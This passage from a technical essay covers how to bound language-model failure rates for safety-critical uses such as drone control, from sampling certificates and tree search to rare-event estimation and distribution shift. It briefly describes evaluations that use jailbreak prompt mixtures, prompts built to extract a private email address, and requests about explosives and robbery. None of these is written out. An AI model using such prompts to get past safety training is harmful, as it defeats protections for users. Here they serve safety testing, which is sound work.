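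Because of these precautions, certifying a model takes a large sample when its error rate is close to the limit. In *Provable Limits*, one model had an error rate of 8.1% on test questions and passed with a limit of 20%. With a limit of 10%, no model passed on any set of questions, because the samples were too small to show that a model with a measured error rate of 8% had a true rate below 10%.

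### Random prompts and random answers

Chance enters each run twice, when the program draws an instruction and when the model draws its answer. If D(x) is the probability of instruction x, and q(x) is the probability that the model's answer to x fails, the overall failure probability is

p = Σ D(x) · q(x), summed over all instructions

Each sample used to bound p should come from a newly drawn instruction, because repeated answers to the same instruction aren't independent. Suppose the model always fails on 1% of phrasings and never on the rest. The company draws 100 phrasings and collects 100 answers to each. There is a 37% chance that it draws none of the bad phrasings, in which case it sees 10,000 successes. An analyst who treated these as 10,000 independent samples would report an upper bound of 0.03%, far below the true failure rate of 1%. The 100 phrasings support a bound of only about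 3%.

It also matters whether the failures are random or systematic. A second model with the same overall failure rate might fail 1% of the time on every phrasing. The company could run this model three times on each instruction and take the majority answer. At least two of the three runs would then have to fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Voting wouldn't help the first model, because its failures are systematic and all three runs would fail together. The company can't tell from p alone which of the two models it has.

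### Lumos and the certifiers before it

Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign have built several systems that produce sampling certificates for language models. In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) generated questions from knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and the relations between them. Their program follows a random chain of relations, writes a question whose answer is at the end of the chain, and supplies background text for every step. In a harder version, it shuffles the text and adds passages about similar but irrelevant things. Because the correct answer comes from the graph, judging a model's response only requires matching text.

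Each certificate used 250 questions. On general knowledge, the 95% bounds on GPT-4o's probability of a correct answer averaged 0.80 to 0.89 for the plain questions and 0.62 to 0.74 with the irrelevant passages. On medical questions, the bounds were 0.97 to 1.00 and fell to 0.85 to 0.95. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4o, but the drop shows how much a certificate can change when testers make the same task a little messier. The general-knowledge averages combine 50 certificates per model, each with up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so two or three of the 50 could be wrong.

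*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu et al., 2025) tests whether a model's answers change when a prompt mentions a woman instead of a man, or a black person instead of a white one. Each sample is a set of such prompts with the same random text in front. In some tests, that text mixed instructions from known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Mistral 7B gave unbiased answers 100% of the time on one dataset without added text, but with the jailbreak mixtures the average bounds on that rate were 22% to 42%.

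Each of these certificates used only 50 samples, so even a perfect score gives a lower limit of 0.93. Many of the tested models reached about that level, and the certificates can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in twenty runs. The judge for this dataset agreed with human opinion only 76% of the time.

Lumos replaces these separate programs with one language. A tester describes possible scenarios as a graph, samples part of it, and turns that part into a prompt. The language can also express an earlier test in which each sample is a whole conversation of three related questions that fails if any answer is harmful. The same approach would suit a drone mission with several steps.

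Its new examples come from driving. A simulator draws a street scene, and a model that accepts images answers a question about it. Chaudhary and colleagues used 200 samples for each certificate and always took the model's highest-scoring token, so only the scenes varied. These are the 95% bounds on the probability of a correct answer:

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
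| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.58–0.73 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.76–0.88 | 0.81–0.91 |

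The intervals are valid for the specifications as written, but some of the specifications are poor measures of safe driving. Chaudhary and colleagues describe Qwen's result on right turns in the rain as a critical safety risk, but the correct answer to that question was always "yes", so a program that said "yes" to everything would have scored 100%. In one of the counted failures, Qwen advised against turning because visibility was poor, an answer many driving instructors would accept. LLaVA's failure was much more worrying: it answered that the road was clear when a barrier stood in front of the car.

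Lumos can also account for both kinds of chance at once. In one test, it drew 50 prompts designed to make a model reveal a private email address. For each prompt, a program called Beaver calculated bounds on the probability of a safe answer across everything the model could write. Lumos then used a bound for averages to combine the 50 results. Over ten such tests of Qwen3 4B, the bounds on the probability of a safe answer averaged 0.52 to 0.76. When the researchers instead drew one answer per prompt with the model's default settings, the bounds were 0.94 to 0.99. They attribute the difference to the default settings, which don't cover all the answers that Beaver counts. A certificate therefore applies only to the settings used in the test, and a developer who raises the temperature needs a new one.

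### Lower bounds from the tree of possible answers

When the prompt is fixed, the only randomness is in which tokens the model samples, and anyone with access to the weights can compute the probabilities of those tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to prove a lower bound on the probability that a model fails.

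A language model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The root is the prompt, each branch is a possible next token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose a drone's operator asks for a climb to thirty metres. The model begins with "climb" with probability 0.9, continues with "to" with probability 0.95, and then produces "300" with probability 0.006. The probability of this path is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.006, or about 0.5%. If the specification treats the command as wrong whatever follows "300", the whole branch counts as a failure, and the model's failure probability for this prompt is at least 0.5%. If the search finds another wrong branch, such as "ascend to 300", its probability adds to this lower bound.

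Nobody can search the whole tree. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 128 tokens, it has 10^640 endpoints. Nazeri and colleagues look for the failures as follows:

1. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model and record the tested model's internal activity as it processes each one.
2. They subtract the average activity for the harmless answers from the average for the harmful ones. The difference gives a direction that tends to go with harmful text.
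3. The search repeatedly extends the unfinished answer that scores best on a combination of its probability and its similarity to that direction.
4. When the judge marks an unfinished answer as harmful, the search adds its probability to the lower bound and leaves that branch.

A misleading direction in step 2 can only slow the search. Every failure the search adds to the bound is real according to the judge, so the bound holds with certainty. In most of the experiments, the judge was a list of forbidden words.

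Nazeri and colleagues tested Phi-4 and two small Llama models on requests such as how to make an explosive or rob a bank. They compared their search with ordinary sampling, giving each method 1,000 tokens, and restricted the model to its 10 or 20 likeliest tokens at each step. Four of their results show how much the comparison varies:

| Request and model | Temperature | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
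|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8 | 0 to 0.049 | 6e-7 |
| Explosive, Phi-4 | 1.0 | 0 to 0.284 | 3e-14 |
| Bank robbery, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 0.024 to 0.207 | 4e-9 |
| Wi-Fi hacking, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 0.027 to 0.235 | 6e-16 |

In the first two rows, sampling found no failures, but the tree search proved that some exist. In the last two, failures were common enough for sampling to find them. Its lower bounds there are at least millions of times higher than the tree search's, because the search added up a few very unlikely answers and missed the likely ones. The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, because 1,000 tokens are enough for only a few dozen answers. The interval for Phi-4 corresponds to about eleven answers.

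A lower bound can show that a model is unfit for a role. Suppose the model's failure rate on a drone instruction had the same lower bound as the first row, 6e-7, and the instruction arrived once per flight hour. If a wrong answer could by itself cause a catastrophe, the failure rate would be at least 600 times the limit for large aeroplanes. More testing couldn't make the model fit for the role, but the developers could retrain it or block the instruction.

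The result for Phi-4 can't show that the model is fit, even though 3e-14 is far below any limit in aviation, because that value is only a lower bound on the true probability. The eleven sampled answers rule out only rates above about 28%. To prove from the tree that the model meets a limit of 1e-9, the search would have to complete harmless answers until they accounted for all but a billionth of the probability.

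### How RoMA and gRoMA estimate rare failures

Clopper-Pearson uses only the number of failures, so a run in which the model nearly failed counts the same as one in which it was never close. RoMA, a tool that Levy and a colleague published in 2021, also uses how close each run came. Levy and Perl describe how it tests a neural network that sorts inputs into categories, such as "pedestrian" and "empty road":

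1. RoMA takes one input that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. No alteration exceeds a set size, ε.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong category.
3. It uses the Anderson-Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they don't, it applies a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score y with (y^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln y if λ is zero. It chooses λ to make the result as close to a bell curve as possible and repeats the check.
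5. From the mean μ and standard deviation σ, it calculates the probability that a score passes the failure threshold c: 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value.

Suppose 1,000 altered images give wrong-category scores with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated failure probability is 1e-9. With no failures among the same 1,000 images, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.3%, three million times higher.

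The entire difference comes from assuming that the bell curve continues far beyond the data. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is typically a little over three standard deviations above the mean, so the test in step 3 has no data to check near six standard deviations. Small errors also have a large effect at that distance. If the true standard deviation were 0.055 instead of 0.05, the failure probability would be about 25 times higher.

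Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact results on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That is good evidence that RoMA can quickly estimate the rate of common failures. But an error of up to one percentage point could be ten million times larger than a failure rate of 1e-9, so the comparison doesn't show whether RoMA can measure failures that rare.

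RoMA is harder to apply to language models. When researchers changed single characters in sentences to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the normality test even after the Box-Cox transformation. RoMA's estimates were still close, with 94.44% against a true value of 94.61% in one case and 93.94% against 93.84% in another. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost in such cases. They suggest testing a related kind of change instead, such as replacing words with synonyms, for which the scores usually pass the normality test. The result would be valid for synonyms, but it would not cover the typing errors that a drone's operator would still make.

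RoMA also needs a fixed list of categories, with a score for each. A model that writes a flight plan chooses from its whole vocabulary at every step, and many different plans may be correct. To use RoMA, a developer would have to reduce the task to a choice among a few commands.

RoMA covers the surroundings of one input, and gRoMA extends it to a whole category. It draws many inputs from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of that average. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is off by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For a confidence of 1 − α, this requires

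n = ln(2/α) / (2t²)

With Hoeffding's inequality, an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 inputs, and an error of 1e-9 requires about 1.8e18. A computer that checked a billion images per second would need 58 years for the larger number, and each check is a full RoMA run with many altered copies. Clopper-Pearson would need about three billion runs without a failure, because it uses the fact that the observed rate is close to zero and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't. Even 1.8e18 inputs would not correct a wrong bell-curve assumption, since Hoeffding's inequality covers only the error from gRoMA's random sampling of inputs.

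Another, simpler gap is that gRoMA evaluates only inputs that the network gets right before they are altered. A network that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in clear images could still receive an excellent score, so an authority would have to count those errors separately.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage proposal

Levy and Perl want regulators to use RoMA and gRoMA under laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to control risk but sets no numerical limit. First, an authority would publicly set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input changes, ε, that the system must handle. Levy and Perl regard δ as a value judgment, like a speed limit, that engineers shouldn't make alone. The developer would then run both tools, and the system would pass if the upper bound on its failure rate was no higher than δ. The developer would repeat the test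 after every significant update. An outside body could also run the test without seeing the model's weights.

The authority can also divide δ among different conditions. In their emergency-brake example, Levy and Perl use glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise:

Σ ω_i · P(failure | ε_i) ≤ δ

Here ω_i is how often the system meets condition i. This makes the developer state how common each hazard is, and it shows which one uses up most of the allowance.

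The order of the two stages is the best part of the proposal. A developer who has already seen the test results will be tempted to choose a limit that the system meets, and publishing δ before testing prevents this. A published ε is just as useful for language models. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the format of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time, which a test with only one format would have missed.

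The braking example doesn't show that the second stage works, because Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate. They only describe what would happen if the network met or missed the 1e-9 limit. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required number of samples in advance, but they don't give the number. The limit is per hour, while the test measures failures per altered image, and they don't convert between the two, although a car's camera may take 100,000 images an hour.

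An authority could adopt the first stage without RoMA. If it set δ at one failure in a thousand instructions and published the program that generates the instructions, a developer could meet the limit by completing about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. The Clopper-Pearson bound from those runs would not assume a normal distribution, and it would apply to generated text as well as to categories.

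## Whether sampling can reach one failure in a billion flight hours

To support the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, one in a billion flight hours, a test needs far more than 3,000 runs. With no failures and 95% confidence, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives

hours needed = −ln(0.05) / 1e-9 ≈ 3 billion

One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to fly three billion hours. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years.

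### Why engineers gave up on measuring it

Butler and Finelli turned this sum into a general argument in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, so it must average ten billion hours between failures. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years on average with a single test unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units running side by side.

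Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined shortcuts, such as fixing each error as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the curve. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended that trend to the required rate and found that the team would have to remove 23 errors, and that finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

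Alternatively, separate teams could write three versions of the program, and the system could follow the majority. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. Two versions fail together about once in 100 million hours if the failures are independent, but the system could fail as often as once in a hundred hours if they aren't. Knight and Leveson ran a million inputs through 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers who want to rely on the vote therefore have to measure the joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

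Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered arguments based on good engineering practice and on combining different kinds of evidence. They concluded that even combined evidence fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. An authority could then refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a weaker requirement as a political decision about risk. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but that in practice the bound is not low enough for avionics.

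Later writers often cited Littlewood and Strigini for the claim that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they deny setting a fixed limit. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for, and both can change.

### From flight hours to decisions

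Butler and Finelli left one exception. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so a test of it can hardly run faster than real time. A system that receives few inputs in service, and that testers can run quickly, needs far less testing. To find the permitted failure probability per input, they used

p = −ln(1 − P) / (K · t)

where P is the permitted probability of failure in t hours and K is the number of inputs per hour. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their ten-hour example needs more than a million years of testing at ten inputs a second, but only 16 days at one input a month. They set the exception aside because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and aren't usually real-time systems.

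A language model that plans or advises is a slow system. It may take seconds to answer, but testers can run thousands of identical copies at once. Butler and Finelli had assumed expensive hardware, of which a company could rarely afford to test more than ten units. The table shows what the limit of 1e-9 per flight hour requires if every wrong decision would cause a catastrophe:

| Decisions per flight hour | Limit per decision | Samples needed without a failure |
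|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e-9 | 3 billion |
| 60 | 1.7e-11 | 180 billion |
| 3,600 (one a second) | 2.8e-13 | 11 trillion |
| 36,000 (ten a second) | 2.8e-14 | 110 trillion |

The conversion also assumes that every decision has the same chance of failing. Testers can avoid this assumption by counting failed one-hour missions instead of failed decisions, but they then need three billion missions. At 60 decisions per mission, that is 180 billion decisions, which is about as much testing as before.

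### What 180 billion decisions would cost

Suppose the model reads and writes 1,000 tokens in total for each decision. The test then uses 180 trillion tokens. Providers charge very different prices for small and large models and change them often, so these three prices are assumptions:

| Price per million tokens | Cost of the test |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | $18 million |
| $1 | $180 million |
| $10 | $1.8 billion |

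A company that ran its own small model could pay less. A network with three billion weights performs about six billion operations per token, or 1.1e24 for the whole test. A thousand data-centre processors, each sustaining 4e14 operations a second, would finish in about a month. At $2 an hour each, they would cost $1.5 million. Simulating the three billion flight hours would add another $1.5 million if one processor core can simulate a hundred hours of flight in an hour, for five cents.

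Developing a new airliner costs more than ten billion dollars, so a manufacturer could afford this test. If a language model makes one decision a minute, the number of samples is no longer what prevents sampling from reaching one failure in a billion flight hours. It might still be at ten decisions a second, because the test would cost 600 times as much, or about $11 billion at the lowest of the three prices.

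Passing the test is much harder than paying for it. To have a 95% chance of completing 180 billion decisions without a failure, a model would need a failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit. The drone controllers that Ramos Silva and Burke tested failed more than a hundred times in 1,010 simulated flights, so they would have failed a test of this kind almost immediately.

The answers also have to be judged by a program, because a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 57,000 years. If the program wrongly rejects one good answer in a billion, engineers get 180 false alarms to investigate, which they could manage. But if it always accepts a certain kind of bad answer, no number of samples will reveal the problem. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the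 judging program. For example, engineers who think there is a 10% chance that a defect in the test program hides failures can't get much more than 90% confidence from the test, however long it runs.

The samples must also represent real flights. If one situation in a billion is of a kind the simulator never produces, and the model fails in 2% of those, the failure rate from these situations alone is 2e-11, which exceeds the limit of 1.7e-11.

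### Turning a safety target into a model requirement

The 180 billion figure assumes that a single wrong answer causes the catastrophe. In most designs, other parts would have to fail too, or the model would have to be wrong several times, so engineers can give it a less demanding limit. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example with an image-recognition network. The network looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and the system warns the pilots if they approach one. Pai derives the requirement as follows:

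1. A wrong or missing alert is a minor failure condition, with a limit of one in a thousand flight hours.
2. A fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to this condition, assigns part of that allowance to signs the network misses. After adjusting for an average of two signs per flight, Pai arrives at a limit of 2e-4, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.
3. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so it misses the sign only if the network misses it in seven or more.
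4. If m is the chance of missing the sign in one image and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it altogether is Σ C(12, k) · m^k · (1 − m)^(12 − k), summed over k from 7 to 12.
5. This sum equals 2e-4 when m is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

A network that misses the sign in one image in ten can therefore meet a target of one missed sign in 5,000. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that about 26,400 independent images would be enough to estimate the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points.

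The large reduction in step 4 comes from assuming that misses are independent, but the 12 images show the same sign from nearly the same angle, so glare that hides it in one image probably hides it in the next. In the worst case, where the network misses either all 12 or none, a 10% miss rate per image means the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that the misses aren't independent. He uses the formula only to set the requirement and says that engineers must verify it with realistic sequences of images. Testing the target directly would take about 15,000 taxi operations without a missed sign. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work and notes that this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

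Suppose developers use two different language models, and a wrong command takes effect only if both give it. If the models' errors were independent, each would need a failure rate of only 4e-6 per decision for the pair to meet the limit of 1.7e-11, and about 730,000 samples would be enough to test each one. But both models probably learned from much of the same text, and both receive the same ambiguous instruction, so they may make the same mistakes. Without assuming independence, developers have to test the pair together, which again takes 180 billion samples.

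### Estimates that need fewer samples

Several methods find rare failures by spending more of the test on situations where they are likely. Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution Q in which the suspected problems are common, and then corrects for this. If D(x) is the probability of prompt x in service, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) · Σ D(x) / Q(x), summed over the sampled prompts on which the model fails

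Suppose one instruction in a billion has a garbled altitude, and testers garble half of their 10,000 samples. Each failure on a garbled instruction then counts as 2e-9 of a failure. If the model gets 500 of the 5,000 garbled instructions wrong, the estimated failure rate is 1e-10 per instruction. An ordinary test would need tens of billions of samples to measure a rate that low.

The estimate is correct on average, but it can miss any failure the testers didn't suspect. It gives a valid upper bound only if the testers can limit the ratio D(x)/Q(x) for every possible prompt. In this example, the ratio for ordinary instructions is about 2, because they make up only half of the test. A test with no failures then gives an upper bound of 6/n, twice that of plain sampling. The largest ratio is always at least 1, so importance sampling can't improve the zero-failure bound without further knowledge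 about where the failures are.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two methods on small language models that always chose the highest-scoring token. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that led to a rare output, did better than fitting a probability distribution to the models' scores and extending it to rare values. Both methods beat plain sampling. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs the search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate is zero, which is dangerous in a safety assessment because it makes a possible failure look impossible.

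Parulekar and Liu use another method called splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones:

P(failure) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(failure | last level)

A drone test could measure how close each simulated flight comes to the ground. Testers run 1,000 flights, keep the 100 that come closest, and make varied copies of those until they have 1,000 again. After nine rounds, they reach events with a probability of about 1e-9, using roughly 9,000 flights instead of billions. Under ideal conditions, the typical error in the estimated probability is about 28%.

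This works only if dangerous flights develop from near misses. A language model that reads "thirteen" as "thirty" may give a normal command for every other instruction, leaving no near misses to follow. Parulekar and Liu vary the numbers inside the network instead of searching through text. They guide this variation with a distribution fitted to the network's normal activity, and acknowledge that any mismatch between that distribution and the real one can bias the result.

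They tested models with one, two and four layers, on outputs with probabilities between 1e-9 and 1e-5. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the best earlier method on two models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A cautious authority might prefer overestimates, but it could not treat these estimates as upper bounds.

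Researchers have also applied adaptive stress testing to ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. A search algorithm controls the parts of a simulated encounter that the system doesn't, such as the pilots' reactions and the other aircraft's movements. An encounter scores higher the closer the aircraft come to colliding and the more likely the events are, and the algorithm searches for the highest score. This gives engineers realistic failures to study and fix, but not the total probability of failure, because the search may miss other failures that are just as likely.

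The last group of methods extends a trend from common events to rare ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calculates, for each test prompt, the probability e that the model's answer shows an unwanted behaviour. It converts e to a score, −ln(−ln e), and assumes that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. It then fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of prompts. For example, if the worst of 100 drone instructions has a 1e-6 chance of producing a dangerous command, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1e-5 chance, the line predicts about 7e-5 for the worst of 10,000 and 3e-4 for the worst of 100,000.

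Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. That is useful as an early warning before a company releases a chatbot. But across all their experiments, the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 100,000 tested instructions to 180 billion would be a nearly two-million-fold increase, and nobody has shown that the line stays straight that far. Nazeri and colleagues point out that neither Wu and Hilton nor Jones and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee that their estimates are correct.

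### Valid bounds from additional knowledge

Testers can get a valid bound from fewer samples only if they know something the samples don't provide. Suppose engineers can prove that a drone's other software makes every wrong command harmless except during the last few metres of a landing in strong wind, and that only one decision in a million occurs there. The testers can take all their samples from those last few metres. The model needs a failure rate below 1.7e-5 there, and about 180,000 samples without a failure would show it. The bound is valid as long as both the proof and the one-in-a-million figure are correct.

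Access to the weights helps less, because it removes the randomness in the model's answers but not the need for a huge sample of instructions. Suppose the testers calculate the exact probability of a specific wrong command, such as "climb to 300", and it is at most 1e-13 for each of n sampled instructions. They can then be 95% confident that the probability is higher for no more than about 3/n of all instructions. The model could fail every time on those, so the bound on its overall failure rate is 1e-13 + 3/n. Making 3/n small enough still takes about 180 billion instructions.

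Conservative Bayesian inference uses evidence from before the test. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, engineers first state how probable they think every possible failure rate is, then update those probabilities with the test results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that nobody can justify such a complete set of beliefs, and that its details strongly affect the result when a test produces few or no failures. They ask engineers only for their confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε. They then calculate the result for the least favourable complete set of beliefs that agrees with this partial one.

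After a test with no failures, the least favourable case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit p that the engineers want to show. To reach confidence c, the test must last approximately

n = ln[ c · (1 − θ) / ((1 − c) · θ) ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. A conventional test needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Engineers who start with 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers need only 69 million, but those who start with 10% confidence need 476 million.

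For an aircraft with a limit of 1e-9 per flight hour and a design goal of 1e-11, the same formula gives:

| Confidence in the design goal before testing | Flight hours without a failure | Decisions, at 60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 billion | 310 billion |
| 50% | 3.0 billion | 180 billion |
| 90% | 0.75 billion | 45 billion |

Even a prior belief of 90% reduces the test only to a quarter of its usual length. At 95%, the formula requires no test, since the engineers already have the confidence they wanted. The method therefore depends on where the belief comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems and the verification of simple safety components that don't use machine learning. Language models have no such record in aircraft. If the 90% comes from verifying a simple component that blocks dangerous commands, it is mainly evidence about that component.

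The result is valid only for the measure it was derived for. Zhao and colleagues show that the beliefs that are least favourable for one measure, such as confidence in a limit, can be too optimistic for another, such as the expected failure rate. The test records can also lack important detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides when to override a self-driving car. In their example, the monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record four failures without distinguishing the two kinds. They find that claims based on such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic, even when engineers try to use the data cautiously.

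A failure during the test greatly increases the mileage needed. After one fatal accident, the conservative method needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12e-9 deaths per mile, even with 90% initial confidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely needs 1.15 billion miles.

Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much an earlier test counts after an update, which matters for language models because their developers replace them often. Suppose the old version of the car has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, far more than the old version needed. The same figures apply if an unchanged car moves to another city and engineers are equally sure that it will be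 at least as safe there.

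## What must hold for a test result to apply in flight

A language model's inputs change when it moves from the test computer to an aircraft. A sampling certificate describes one version of the model, on one input distribution, as scored by one judge. The smaller the claimed failure rate, the more closely all three must match conditions in flight.

### When flight inputs differ from test inputs

The tested failure rate is Σ D(x) · q(x), the probability of each instruction times the chance that the model gets it wrong, added up. In flight, a different distribution, E(x), takes the place of D(x). Statisticians often measure the gap between two distributions by their total variation distance:

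d = ½ Σ |E(x) − D(x)|, summed over all instructions

This is the amount of probability that has moved from some instructions to others. In the worst case, it has all moved from instructions the model handles perfectly to instructions it always gets wrong, so

flight failure rate ≤ tested failure rate + d

Suppose the drone company's test program always gives altitudes in metres, but one real instruction in a hundred gives them in feet. Then d is at least 1%. If the model reads those altitudes as metres, about 1% of instructions fail in flight, however well the test went.

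To support a claimed failure probability of 1e-9, the distribution of test instructions must match that of real traffic to within about 1e-9. The company would have to record about three billion instructions from actual flights, not simulated runs, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one instruction of a kind that makes up a billionth of real traffic.

Showing that d is large is much easier. If someone sees one instruction that is equally likely to come from the test or from a flight, the best possible guess about its source is right with probability (1 + d)/2. A simple program that guesses right 51% of the time therefore proves that d is at least 2%. A program that does no better than chance gives little evidence that d is small, because a better program might succeed.

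Engineers get a more useful bound if they can limit the ratio between the two distributions. If no instruction is more than c times as common in flight as in the test, the flight failure rate is at most c times the tested one. Rare failures then stay rare. But the limit has to hold for every instruction, and the ratio is infinite for any instruction the test program can't write. If instructions that break the limit make up a share η of real traffic, the bound becomes c · p + η, where p is the tested rate. The table starts from a tested bound of 1e-9:

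| What engineers know about the difference | Bound on the flight failure rate |
|---|---|
| d is at most 1e-9 | 2e-9 |
| d is at most 1e-6 | About 1e-6 |
| No instruction is more than twice as common in flight | 2e-9 |
| No instruction is more than 100 times as common in flight | 1e-7 |
| At most twice as common, except for one instruction in a million | About 1e-6 |

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) builds a similar allowance into its guarantees for robots, but it compares outcomes rather than inputs, using the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between simulated and real results. This distance may be much smaller than d, because very different inputs can lead to similar results. When each run simply passes or fails, however, the distance equals the amount by which the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one, so an engineer who assumes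 a value for it is assuming what the tests were meant to establish.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the added risk when inputs shift, based on the size of the shift and how quickly the network's output can change with its input. It also assumes the right answer to each input stays the same. The bound suits sensor readings, where a slightly different input usually calls for a slightly different response. But a good language model has to respond very differently to "descend to 30" and "descend to 300", which differ by one character, so a limit on how fast its output changes would be too loose to help.

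Another difficulty is that the model changes its own inputs. A drone that takes a different route sees different obstacles, and operators learn which phrasings work. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes the same effect in electricity grids, where a controller's decisions move the grid away from the conditions in the historical data. Engineers could reweight the old data if they knew the ratio between the new and old distributions, but they don't. The paper proposes taking a fresh sample from actual operation and checking those cases properly.

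For a drone, the company could run the model during ordinary flights while a person keeps control, record what the model would have commanded, and judge those commands afterwards. At 60 instructions an hour, 50 flight hours give 3,000 real instructions, enough to support a bound of one failure in a thousand if no failures occur and the instructions are independent. A thousand drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year would supply 60 million instructions a year, enough to support a bound of 5e-8 under the same conditions. That fleet would need about 3,000 years to reach 1.7e-11, the limit per decision for a catastrophic condition.

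Proof can also make a test result depend less on the distribution of inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines sampling with a solver that proves a program safe for whole regions of its inputs. In the paper's example, the solver proves the program safe for every input below 50, and testers sample only from the rest, which make up 0.57% of expected inputs. The proof holds however common each input is, but the 0.57% is calculated for inputs that average 10. If they averaged 12.5 in service, the unproved share would be 1.7%, almost three times as large. The tool handles ordinary programs with whole-number inputs, so in a drone it would apply to the code around a language model and not to the model itself.

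### Why an operational design domain for language is hard to write

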